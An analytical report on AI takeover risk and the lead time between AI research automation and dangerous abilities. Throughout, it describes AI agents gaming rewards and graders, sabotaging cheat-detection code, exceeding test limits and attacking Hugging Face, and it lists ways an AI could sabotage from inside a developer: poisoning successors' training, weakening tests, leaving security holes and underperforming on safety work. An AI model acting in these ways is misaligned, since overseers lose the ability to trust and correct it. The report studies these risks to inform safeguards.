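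If no system had achieved autonomous survival by November 2026, High in self-improvement came first, though nobody knows how long the lead time will be. Developers' ratings won't help much in dating when autonomous survival arrives, partly because Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a full threshold in 2024. Survival could still come before full research automation, since a system that only has to keep itself running doesn't need original ideas or good judgement about experiments.

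### Why long tasks might teach both skill and cheating

A system that does research has to keep working on a problem for hours or days and find ways around obstacles. Developers train models to do this by rewarding success. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that in practice this training rewards models for convincing people that they have succeeded, by whatever means they can find. Before the July incidents, METR had found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent that has learned to get around every obstacle may also try to get around a security barrier. The internal model at Hugging Face fits this account, since OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, according to its technical report as quoted by CyberScoop.

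*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in 2025, gives experimental evidence that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to programming rewards. When asked to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

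If ordinary training has the same effect, models would tend to develop skill at long tasks and dangerous agency at the same time. Research automation would then tend to appear alongside unauthorised action rather than before it.

The researchers supplied the methods of cheating and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can make a model behave worse elsewhere, but not how often this happens in normal training. They also prevented most of this effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer behaved much worse elsewhere. This suggests that developers may be able to train models for long tasks without making them generally disobedient.

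Other evidence is similarly incomplete. Uuk and colleagues found two independent studies of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. In one line of evidence, models went from simple tricks to tampering directly with their own rewards, and standard safety measures did not fully prevent this. But it happened rarely, and the reviewers had no confirmation that it would arise under natural conditions. They graded the quality and direction of the evidence as "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability.

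The 2026 incidents suggest that cheating isn't limited to artificial experiments, but they don't show that training for long tasks caused it. To test that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with training for persistence and one without, and compare how often they exceeded their authority. GPT-6 Astra is better at research tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and made unrequested attacks more than four times as often in AISI's simulations, but the two models differ in many other ways.

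Developers may also be able to reverse a model's disposition, unlike its abilities. Later versions of a model that has learned to run a computer cluster will rarely lose that skill, but further training could make them more obedient. OpenAI lists changes to both pre-training and reinforcement learning among its responses to the Hugging Face attack. Astra's results came only two months after that attack, so they may provide little evidence of whether the changes work.

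## Could an AI system automate AI research and still be unable to take over?

An AI system could probably automate AI research and still be unable to take over, if taking over means winning an open conflict, because that requires several abilities that AI research doesn't exercise. It is much less clear how long the system would remain unable to win. It also may not need an open conflict, because a system that does a developer's research could corrupt the training of its successors. No AI takeover has happened, so any claim about which capability would come first rests on argument.

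### What winning a conflict would require

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines takeover strictly. AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Christiano helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He gave this definition in the first of three public lectures in Toronto that November, speaking only for himself.

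To reach that position by force, AI systems would need more than research skill:

- **Strategy against opponents.** An experiment doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the experimenter, but armies and security teams do.
- **Concealment.** Preparations would have to stay hidden until it was too late to stop them. Research gives little practice at this, since a researcher's job includes explaining the work.
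- **Persuasion.** The systems would need some people to help them and others to hesitate.
- **Cyber power.** They would have to seize computers and keep them while skilled defenders tried to take them back. This overlaps with research more than anything else here, because both depend on code.
- **Physical or economic resources.** They would need electricity, chips, repairs and perhaps weapons, or the money to pay people who could supply them.

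These can partly replace one another. A system that can persuade people to work for it needs fewer robots, and one that can hack can steal money, so a system wouldn't be safe just because it lacked one of these. A research task is equally hard whoever else has AI, but a system trying to take over would face people with AI systems of their own. If those systems were equally capable and loyal to the people using them, a system able to automate research might still lose. They would help much less if they were copies of the same model as the system trying to take over.

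The clearest reason to expect that an AI system could automate AI research and still be unable to take over is that a takeover would require physical resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that once AI systems in data centres match people generally, bodies and infrastructure become the main limit on their influence. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano's second lecture suggested that AI systems could get around this limit by commandeering robots and other infrastructure that people had already built. But this would work only if the existing robots were capable enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control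 robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is far easier than maintaining a power station.

### The case that research comes first

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Part of the reply concerns order. Its reasoning is roughly this:

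1. AI systems get better at research gradually, and there is no single point at which one suddenly becomes able to improve itself.
2. Making a useful contribution to research takes less ability than defeating humanity.
3. People will use AI systems for research as soon as they are useful.

Weaker systems would therefore have transformed research by the time any system could decisively overpower humanity with some extraordinary new technology. The one alternative Christiano allowed was that the weaker systems might already have killed everyone by more ordinary means. His argument implies that AI would transform research before a takeover that relies on such technology, but not necessarily before other kinds of takeover.

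The second premise matters most, and there is good reason to believe it. A model that can do only a tenth of a researcher's job is still worth using, but a takeover attempt fails if the model can carry out only a tenth of it. Researchers also want the model's help and will correct its mistakes, whereas people resisting a takeover will exploit them.

The best objection is that takeover might be easy if people were careless or divided. If military commanders already relied on an AI system for their plans, for example, it wouldn't have to defeat their army. Christiano's side can reply that people would hand over that much power only to systems that had already proved extremely useful, and AI companies would be using such systems for research by then. This reply seems right for a gradual handover, but it is weaker for a system with one very dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens. Still,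 killing a great many people wouldn't by itself put an AI system in control, because the system would need the survivors to keep its computers running.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows the same order. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted to tell a plausible story from start to finish, because people often talked about an AI takeover without one. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers around late summer, and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) by the end of the year. In the darker of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

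The lead time in this story depends on what counts as the takeover. Nearly three years pass between the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher and the killings. But people lose their best chance to prevent the killings within a few months, when the company keeps using a system it has reason to distrust and that system, still without an army or factories, designs a successor loyal to itself. On thezvi, Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the point of no return from when AI systems are visibly in charge. Safeguards have to be ready before the point of no return.

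A scenario can't show that AI abilities would arrive in the order it describes, because its authors chose that order. They chose it because of recursive self-improvement, in which automated research produces all the other abilities. The stronger that loop is, the less time people would have between research automation and the arrival of the other abilities.

Christiano thinks there might be little time between the automation of AI research and AI systems that could take over. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence, and expected people to lose control of it permanently unless alignment, the work of making AI systems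 do what people intend, became more robust. He also called the evidence for such a rapid acceleration very uncertain. In 2022 he had some hope because AI systems could help with safety research before they became overwhelming, but six months would leave much less time for that.

### The case that both arrive together

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that AI will go through a stage of being brilliant at research but otherwise harmless. A system can't copy the solution to an unsolved problem, so it has to predict the results of its actions, steer towards a distant goal, and find ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this ability isn't tied to any subject, and that a system could also use it to predict and steer people, or to get around a supervisor who might switch it off. Because developers reward systems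 for solving hard problems, training strengthens the ability whether or not anyone wants it outside research.

Soares had made a similar prediction in a 2022 post about what he called the "sharp left turn". He guessed that some AI system would eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for the things it did best. If so, a system good enough to replace the best AI researchers would also be very good at strategy, and research automation would give no warning.

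The main evidence that an AI system could automate AI research and still be unable to take over is that AI skills have so far been very uneven. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano said that AI's advances in mathematics during October exceeded those of the previous decade, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Yet in the same month OpenAI's agents were finishing only a quarter of the tasks that required writing code to run its models. Reasoning good enough for new mathematics had not carried over to ordinary engineering, so there is little reason to assume that it had carried over to politics or war.

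Skill at research also might not carry over to conflict. A system can check a proof or repeat an experiment, but it can't keep attempting a coup until one succeeds, and the people it is trying to predict will lie to it and change their plans.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that today's systems don't yet have the general ability they describe. People still choose the direction of most research. Mowshowitz reports much discussion of "research taste", the judgement needed to come up with good ideas and recognise them, as the main thing AI still lacks. If taste is a general talent for finding plans that work, training that gave a model this talent would complete its research and strategic skills at the same time, and the uneven abilities of 2026's systems would be no guide to what happens next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already reasoning about how to deceive a grader, though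 nobody had asked them to.

Another reply is that any missing skills would follow quickly. Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI research is automated, limits such as the need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than that the abilities arrive together. Research would come first, and the dispute would be about whether the gap lasts weeks or years. The evidence to late 2026 fits the weaker claim better, although a real test would require a fully automated researcher, which nobody has yet built.

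### Sabotage from inside the developer

Everything so far assumes that an AI system would have to defeat people who were trying to stop it. A system that does AI research could work towards a takeover without any open conflict. It might:

- alter training data or rewards so that the next model inherited its goals;
- change the tests so that a dangerous successor passed them;
- leave a weakness in the security around the model's weights;
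- do poor work on safety research while doing good work on everything else.

Such a system would need to hide what it was doing, but it would need little else that open conflict requires. It wouldn't have to persuade a government or control robots, because a more capable successor could do both. The decisive step towards takeover in *AI 2027* is of this kind.

A scenario that Christiano described to Patel also begins inside an AI company. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it as a much worse version of the Hugging Face incident. A swarm of the company's own agents gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, and only after that do they overthrow the American government. A successful agent would therefore get its resources from the company before it faced any outside opponent.

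Sabotage might fail because other models and people would be checking the research, and one discovered flaw could lead to an investigation of everything the system had worked on. An AI system trying to pass its goals to a successor would also face an alignment problem, and it might do no better than developers, who struggle to give their models the goals they intend.

However, even less precise sabotage, such as merely weakening the tests, would make an uncontrolled successor more likely to get through, even one that did not share the original system's goals. The checks may also get worse. Christiano predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, according to BetaKit, so developers would have to rely on AI systems to review one another's work.

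The companies' own security is also in doubt. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Changing a company's code unnoticed is harder than reading it, but those intruders started outside, while an AI system doing research there would already have permission to make changes.

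Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a separate threshold for sabotage. It covers models that the company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. The concern is that such a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. A moderate ability is far less than a model would need to replace every researcher at Anthropic, so a model could cross this threshold while people were still deciding what to study.

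AI systems that do all of a company's research must already have the access that sabotage requires. The opportunity for sabotage therefore arrives at or before full automation, so observing full automation gives no advance warning of it. A company can get advance warning only by measuring whether models could do the research before letting them do it. Anthropic's first test for research automation measures whether models *could* replace its researchers, so it would provide this warning if the company ran it early and waited for the result. Companies that hand over each task as soon as models can do it will get no such warning.

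### Two systems with equal skill

A hypothetical example shows how much a system's access matters. Systems A and B are copies of one model, with identical scores on every test of research skill. The developer lets A run small experiments on models it will never release, and a person repeats the important experiments. B runs most of the laboratory's large training runs and maintains the tests for new models. Suppose each copy hides a deliberate flaw in one task in every 1,000.

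| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks each month | 200 | 10,000 |
| Tasks with a hidden flaw | 0.2 | 10 |
| Share of flaws that checks catch | 99% | 90% |
| Flaws that get through each month | 0.002 | 1 |

B does 50 times as much work as A, and the checks on it miss ten times as large a share of flaws, so B gets 500 times as many flaws past the developer. If flaws occur independently, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 2 per cent for A and almost 100 per cent for B.

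Flaws in their work would also have different consequences. If one of A's experiments were flawed, the developer might adopt a bad method, but someone would probably try the method again before relying on it. A flaw in B's work could go straight into the next model or into the test meant to catch it.

Real sabotage wouldn't be random, because a system that wanted to avoid discovery might do thousands of tasks honestly and wait for one that mattered. This increases the difference between A and B, since B would eventually get such a task and A might never get one. If the developer gave A the same job as B, A would immediately become just as dangerous, with no change in its research score.

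Skill matters as well as access. A much weaker model couldn't do B's job, and nobody would give it the access. A very capable model might not stay confined to A's job, since agents have already broken out of test environments meant to contain them. A and B therefore differ only in access, and that difference lasts only while the developer's security can confine A. Even then, they would count as equally dangerous under a research threshold based only on test scores.

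### How positions moved in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to expect research automation, and with it a possible takeover, much sooner. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She wrote that systems produced by such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

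Lifland's median date for an AI system that could automate all AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown, imply a fair chance that AI able to automate white-collar work follows within months of AI able to automate AI research, and a similar chance that it arrives in 2028 or later. Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that people were using such phrases both for extinction and for a milder, gradual loss of influence.

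Christiano's warnings attracted the most attention. In Toronto he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he described the danger over the following year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow, and thought the risk of takeover would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

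In September he had estimated the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. The change may be smaller than it looks, because someone who believed 4 per cent could also say that the risk was more like 10 than 1, since 4 is proportionally closer to 10. His probability for a sustained acceleration shifted more clearly, rising from 50 per cent to about two thirds in two months, according to Infobae. Besides METR's report and the mathematics, he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours, on which the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year.

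Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and that any figure was a subjective opinion, but his figures do fit together. In Toronto he compared the risk of takeover to a coin flip if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way. Half of the one-in-three chance of superintelligence is about 17 per cent, which is significantly more than 10 per cent. A critic can therefore dispute either the one-in-three chance or the claim that superintelligence would so often end in takeover.

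Erdil disputes how likely superintelligence is. He told Patel that the evidence didn't justify much confidence in a feedback loop that ran on a fixed stock of computers. He put the probability of such a loop over the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in 2025, when he gave a similar acceleration about a 10 per cent chance over a whole decade. His median date for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower probability called for a serious plan, but Erdil thought it was too early for a pause.

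Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about superintelligence, rejects both steps. He and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In a later note about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet still need people and have seen only moderate gains in speed. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He thinks this bottleneck also keeps people in control, provided they have enough opportunities to check what is happening. But he thinks control could break down in fully closed loops of self-improvement, and suggests that governments regulate those directly.

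Even people who expect fast progress disagree about whether it would lead to takeover. Christiano told Patel that it could be hard for humanity to recover from an incident like the one at Hugging Face if it involved a far more advanced model. Mowshowitz suspects in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi) that many people don't believe this. He finds it plausible that such an incident would grow into a takeover, but says the system might instead stop once it got its reward or because going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. He considers losing control in 2027 a realistic but unlikely possibility, and worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

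Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, goes much further. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, an interview with Shapira, he expects recursive self-improvement within a year but still puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take over because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Competition might well hold back a lone system, but it wouldn't help much if the systems cooperated against people, as hundreds of agents did in July against the limits on their test. Nor can it justify a probability of exactly zero.

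Mother Jones describes a takeover by May 2027 as an outlier view. Even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The people raising the alarm are also less independent of one another than they might seem, because they belong to a small community and rely heavily on one METR report whose most important evidence is redacted. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and is married to Christiano. She has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

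## Do these abilities rise together, and how much time would the warning give?

Scores on very different tests of AI ability mostly rise together, so a model that has become much better at research has probably become better at some dangerous things too. This doesn't tell us which abilities will reach their threshold first. The length of a warning depends on how far apart the research and danger thresholds are, and on how fast AI systems improve. Research automation speeds up that improvement, which shortens the warning.

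### One number for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used to measure progress at Anthropic, describes each model's ability with a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to predict the score of a model at any point on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the single number predicts a model's scores very well, which it would not do if different abilities were unrelated.

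Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch gives both numbers). It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so models' ranks on one benchmark typically account for about half of the variation in their ranks on another.

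Some of these pairs had only five models in common, and Epoch warns that the models' release dates matter a great deal. One set of results covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated among children aged five to 15, but much less among children of the same age. A strong correlation over six years therefore doesn't show that two abilities will rise together over the next six months.

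The most direct evidence on dangerous knowledge is older. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or hack a computer. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it treats hazardous knowledge as lowering a model's safety score.) The computing power used in training predicted hazardous knowledge about as well.

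These correlations are high partly because the models vary so widely in size, from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Knowing the facts also falls far short of being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. Still, the models' hazardous knowledge grew along with their other abilities, without anyone having to train them to make weapons.

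Ren and colleagues also measured how well models withstood jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. This resistance, however, correlated negatively with general ability (−0.28 to −0.43), so the more capable models were, if anything, easier to trick. A developer therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because its models become more capable.

### Does one ability drive the others?

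Epoch offers two explanations for why benchmark scores move together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on them all. The scores would look much the same in either case.

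Epoch looked for a difference by breaking the scores down into independent components. The largest accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The analysis also had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

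Researchers have not settled how many separate abilities language models have. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor, while another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

The evidence for a shared ability is better within a single field. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on answers to chemistry questions from a leading model with its safeguards on. The open models became better at dangerous chemistry. This supports the earlier argument that a company training a model to help chemists also teaches it much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. The experiment doesn't show that training a model in AI research would also teach it those things.

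Research skill would give a more reliable warning in a deep world, because the gap between it and a dangerous skill would stay about the same from one model to the next, and developers could learn the gap from past models. In a contingent world, the gap would depend on what each company chose to train and could change with the next model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol almost matched GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking but did not reach High in self-improvement, which suggests that the gap can vary even between models that one company releases on the same day.

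### Parallel trends can be years apart

Time horizons show how two abilities can rise together while one stays far behind the other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

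Operating a computer through its screen is one example. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites measurements by Kwa and Cheng (2025) in which horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as METR's software horizons have done since 2023, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. If they doubled every two months, the same gap would put it only 11 to 13 months behind.

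The computer use example shows that one ability can be about two years ahead of another while both grow in parallel, and that the length of this lead depends partly on how fast they grow. But computer use isn't one of the dangerous abilities, and no comparable measurement exists for guiding a novice to a weapon or for surviving on stolen machines.

### From a gap to a lead time

Suppose that one general ability lies behind both research skill and a dangerous skill, and that it rises at a steady pace of g points a year. AI systems cross the research threshold when this ability reaches θ_R and the danger threshold when it reaches θ_D. The gap between the thresholds is

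d = θ_D − θ_R

and the lead time is

L = d / g.

The correlation between the two skills doesn't appear in the formula. A high correlation makes a research score a good guide to dangerous ability, but it doesn't guarantee any lead. The correlation is perfect whether dangerous skill is always ten points below research skill, always equal to it, or always ten points above it. If the same threshold applies to both, the research signal comes before the danger in the first case, at the same time in the second, and after it in the third. When d is negative, as it seems to have been for OpenAI's ratings of known biological weapons and self-improvement, the signal arrives after the danger.

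Suppose g is 15 points a year, close to Epoch's recent estimate for its index, and d is 10 points. The lead is then 10/15 of a year, or eight months. If AI systems improve 1.9 times as fast, which was METR's estimate for Anthropic, g becomes 28.5 and the lead falls to 10/28.5 of a year, or 4.2 months.

In practice nobody would know the gap exactly. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, and that a developer needs at least six months of warning. At the slower pace, AI covers 7.5 points in six months, so the gap must be at least 7.5 points, which has a probability of about 69 per cent. At the faster pace, the gap must be at least 14.25 points, which has a probability of about 20 per cent.

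| | 15 points a year | 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time if the gap is 10 points | 8 months | 4.2 months |
| Gap needed for six months' warning | 7.5 points | 14.25 points |
| Chance of at least six months' warning | 69% | 20% |
| Chance that the danger comes first | 2% | 2% |

The gap and its standard deviation are assumed, not measured. With a different gap, the lead could be several years or negative. Faster progress changes the time between the thresholds but can't change their order, so the last row stays the same.

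Points on Epoch's index may also differ in size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If every point were twice as large, d and g would change by the same factor and L would stay the same. But if points became harder to gain towards the top of the scale, using the pace of earlier models would underestimate L.

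### The warning shortens its own lead time

Future progress may instead be faster than the past pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That acceleration did not require AI systems to do AI research. If they now do more of it, progress should speed up just as they approach the research threshold.

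Lermen describes the feedback with a simple equation. Let C be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and let it grow in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC.

C then grows exponentially. If the pace of general progress rises in step with C, starting from g₀ when AI crosses the research threshold, the lead time is no longer d/g₀ but

L = (1/k) × ln(1 + kd/g₀).

Suppose the pace doubles every year, so that k is about 0.69. With a gap of 10 points and a starting pace of 15 points a year, the lead falls from 8 months to 6.6. With a gap of 30 points, it falls from 24 months to 15. Longer leads shrink more because the acceleration has more time to build up, so a developer that expects two years' warning based on past trends has more reason to worry about this effect than one that expects only a few months.

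A shorter lead would matter less if AI sped up preparation by the same amount. At 1.9 times the old pace, a safeguard that used to take six months would have to take just over three. Lermen doubts that alignment work will speed up this much. AI systems can improve their coding or mathematics by practising against clear scores, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a system is honest or would accept correction. His argument is strongest for the safeguards that matter most against takeover, and weaker for those with a clearer measure of success, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

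### Computing power and laboratories

Lermen's equation assumes that automated researchers get past every bottleneck, including slow experiments, limited data and a shortage of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, and greater computing power for the rest. If AI makes algorithms improve a times as fast while computing power grows as before, the overall pace is multiplied by

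0.54 + 0.46a.

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would then make overall progress 1.46 times as fast, so an eight-month lead would shrink to 5.5 months instead of four. The smaller reduction offers some protection, but METR's figure of 1.9 already includes this effect, because METR measured how much finished models improved.

METR's view that no major obstacle would stop progress over the following year is weak evidence against bottlenecks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during its assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

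Laboratory work is a firmer obstacle for biology. In Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee observed that proving a new drug works can take months or years of experiments. Faster AI research wouldn't make cells grow faster, so if AI systems can learn to design a weapon only from the results of such experiments, their dangerous skill will rise more slowly than their research skill, and the lead will be longer than d/g.

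But the danger threshold for weapons depends on the help a model can give, and a model may be able to give that help before anyone has used it. In that case, laboratory work delays the attack but not the model's crossing of the threshold. The developer gets some time to correct a mistake, but no extra warning from the research signal.

### Starting from partial automation

A developer can get more time by choosing a lower research threshold. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the company's argument because it left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In that case, a warning tied to full automation would come after the lead time had begun to shrink.

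Before progress accelerated, the developer in the worked example had a 69 per cent chance of getting six months' warning. To keep the same chance at the faster pace, it would have to lower the research threshold by 6.75 points, which would increase the expected gap to 16.75 points. It would then start its precautions about three months earlier than before. If the pace doubled again, the threshold would have to fall by another 14 points.

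A developer can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely, because models crossed the lowest thresholds years ago. Partial automation gives a useful signal only if the developer can tell a real acceleration in research from the ordinary spread of coding tools.

### Davidson's two warning signs

Tom Davidson proposed a way of doing this in what he calls a rough research note, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). His danger threshold is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress means any improvement in AI that doesn't come from more computing power. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, at his threshold it would halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year. Davidson thinks this would probably require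 AI to automate more than 75 per cent of research tasks.

He wants companies to act before that, either when software progress has already doubled and AI is a plausible cause, or when AI can do so many research tasks on its own that a threefold acceleration might soon follow. A company that sees either sign should pause development unless it has strong protection in place. This would include security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model, safeguards against an AI system corrupting its successors, and an outside body that has to approve the most important decisions.

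Davidson includes the task test because a measured doubling of progress gives warning only if progress accelerates gradually. If a new model took a company straight from its normal pace to three times that pace, there would be no period of doubled progress to notice. The test only has to be easy enough that any model failing it almost certainly couldn't cause a threefold acceleration, so it doesn't have to predict how much a model would speed up research. Davidson gives the example of ten research tasks, where fewer than five successes would be reassuring. A model that passed might still be harmless, so the company could pause and give it to a few employees in a controlled trial.

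The measured sign requires three years' worth of progress within 18 months, so that a lucky half-year doesn't set it off. Suppose the pace of software progress starts at its normal level and doubles every 12 months. It reaches the danger threshold, three times the normal level, after 19 months. The average over the previous 18 months doesn't reach double the normal level until just after month 20, so the warning comes about a month too late. Davidson also allows a shorter version, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same example, this version would give the warning around month 15, four months before the threshold. A company that takes his advice to measure every two months could lose up to two of those four months.

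Anthropic may already have triggered the measured sign. Davidson counts only software progress, whereas METR's 1.9 also includes the contribution of computing power. If that contribution was 54 per cent and did not change, software progress must have become about three times as fast:

(1.9 − 0.54) / 0.46 ≈ 3.

That reaches Davidson's danger threshold as well as his warning sign. But the 54 per cent comes from a different measure of ability, METR's baseline is later than Davidson's, and METR attributes some of the acceleration to causes other than AI. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, which METR also considers possible, software progress was about 1.7 times as fast and the warning sign had not appeared. The example still shows that a moderate overall acceleration can hide a much larger one in software.

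A pause would also change the lead time. A developer that stops improving its models sets g to zero in the formula L = d/g, so its own models get no closer to the danger while the pause lasts. But it cannot stop its competitors from improving theirs. Davidson allows for this in a separate proposal for speed limits on AI development, which a company could exceed if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. If only one company acts on a warning, the world may therefore gain much less time than that company does.

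### How late tests use up the warning

All these lead times start when a model crosses a threshold, but people can respond only once they know that it has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the delay. They put every level of danger on a single scale, y, and assume that evaluators judge a system by the most dangerous thing that tests have caught it doing. Tests never give false alarms in this model, but they can miss things. If their sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing of a threshold y\* when the true level has reached y is

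exp(−k(y − y\*)).

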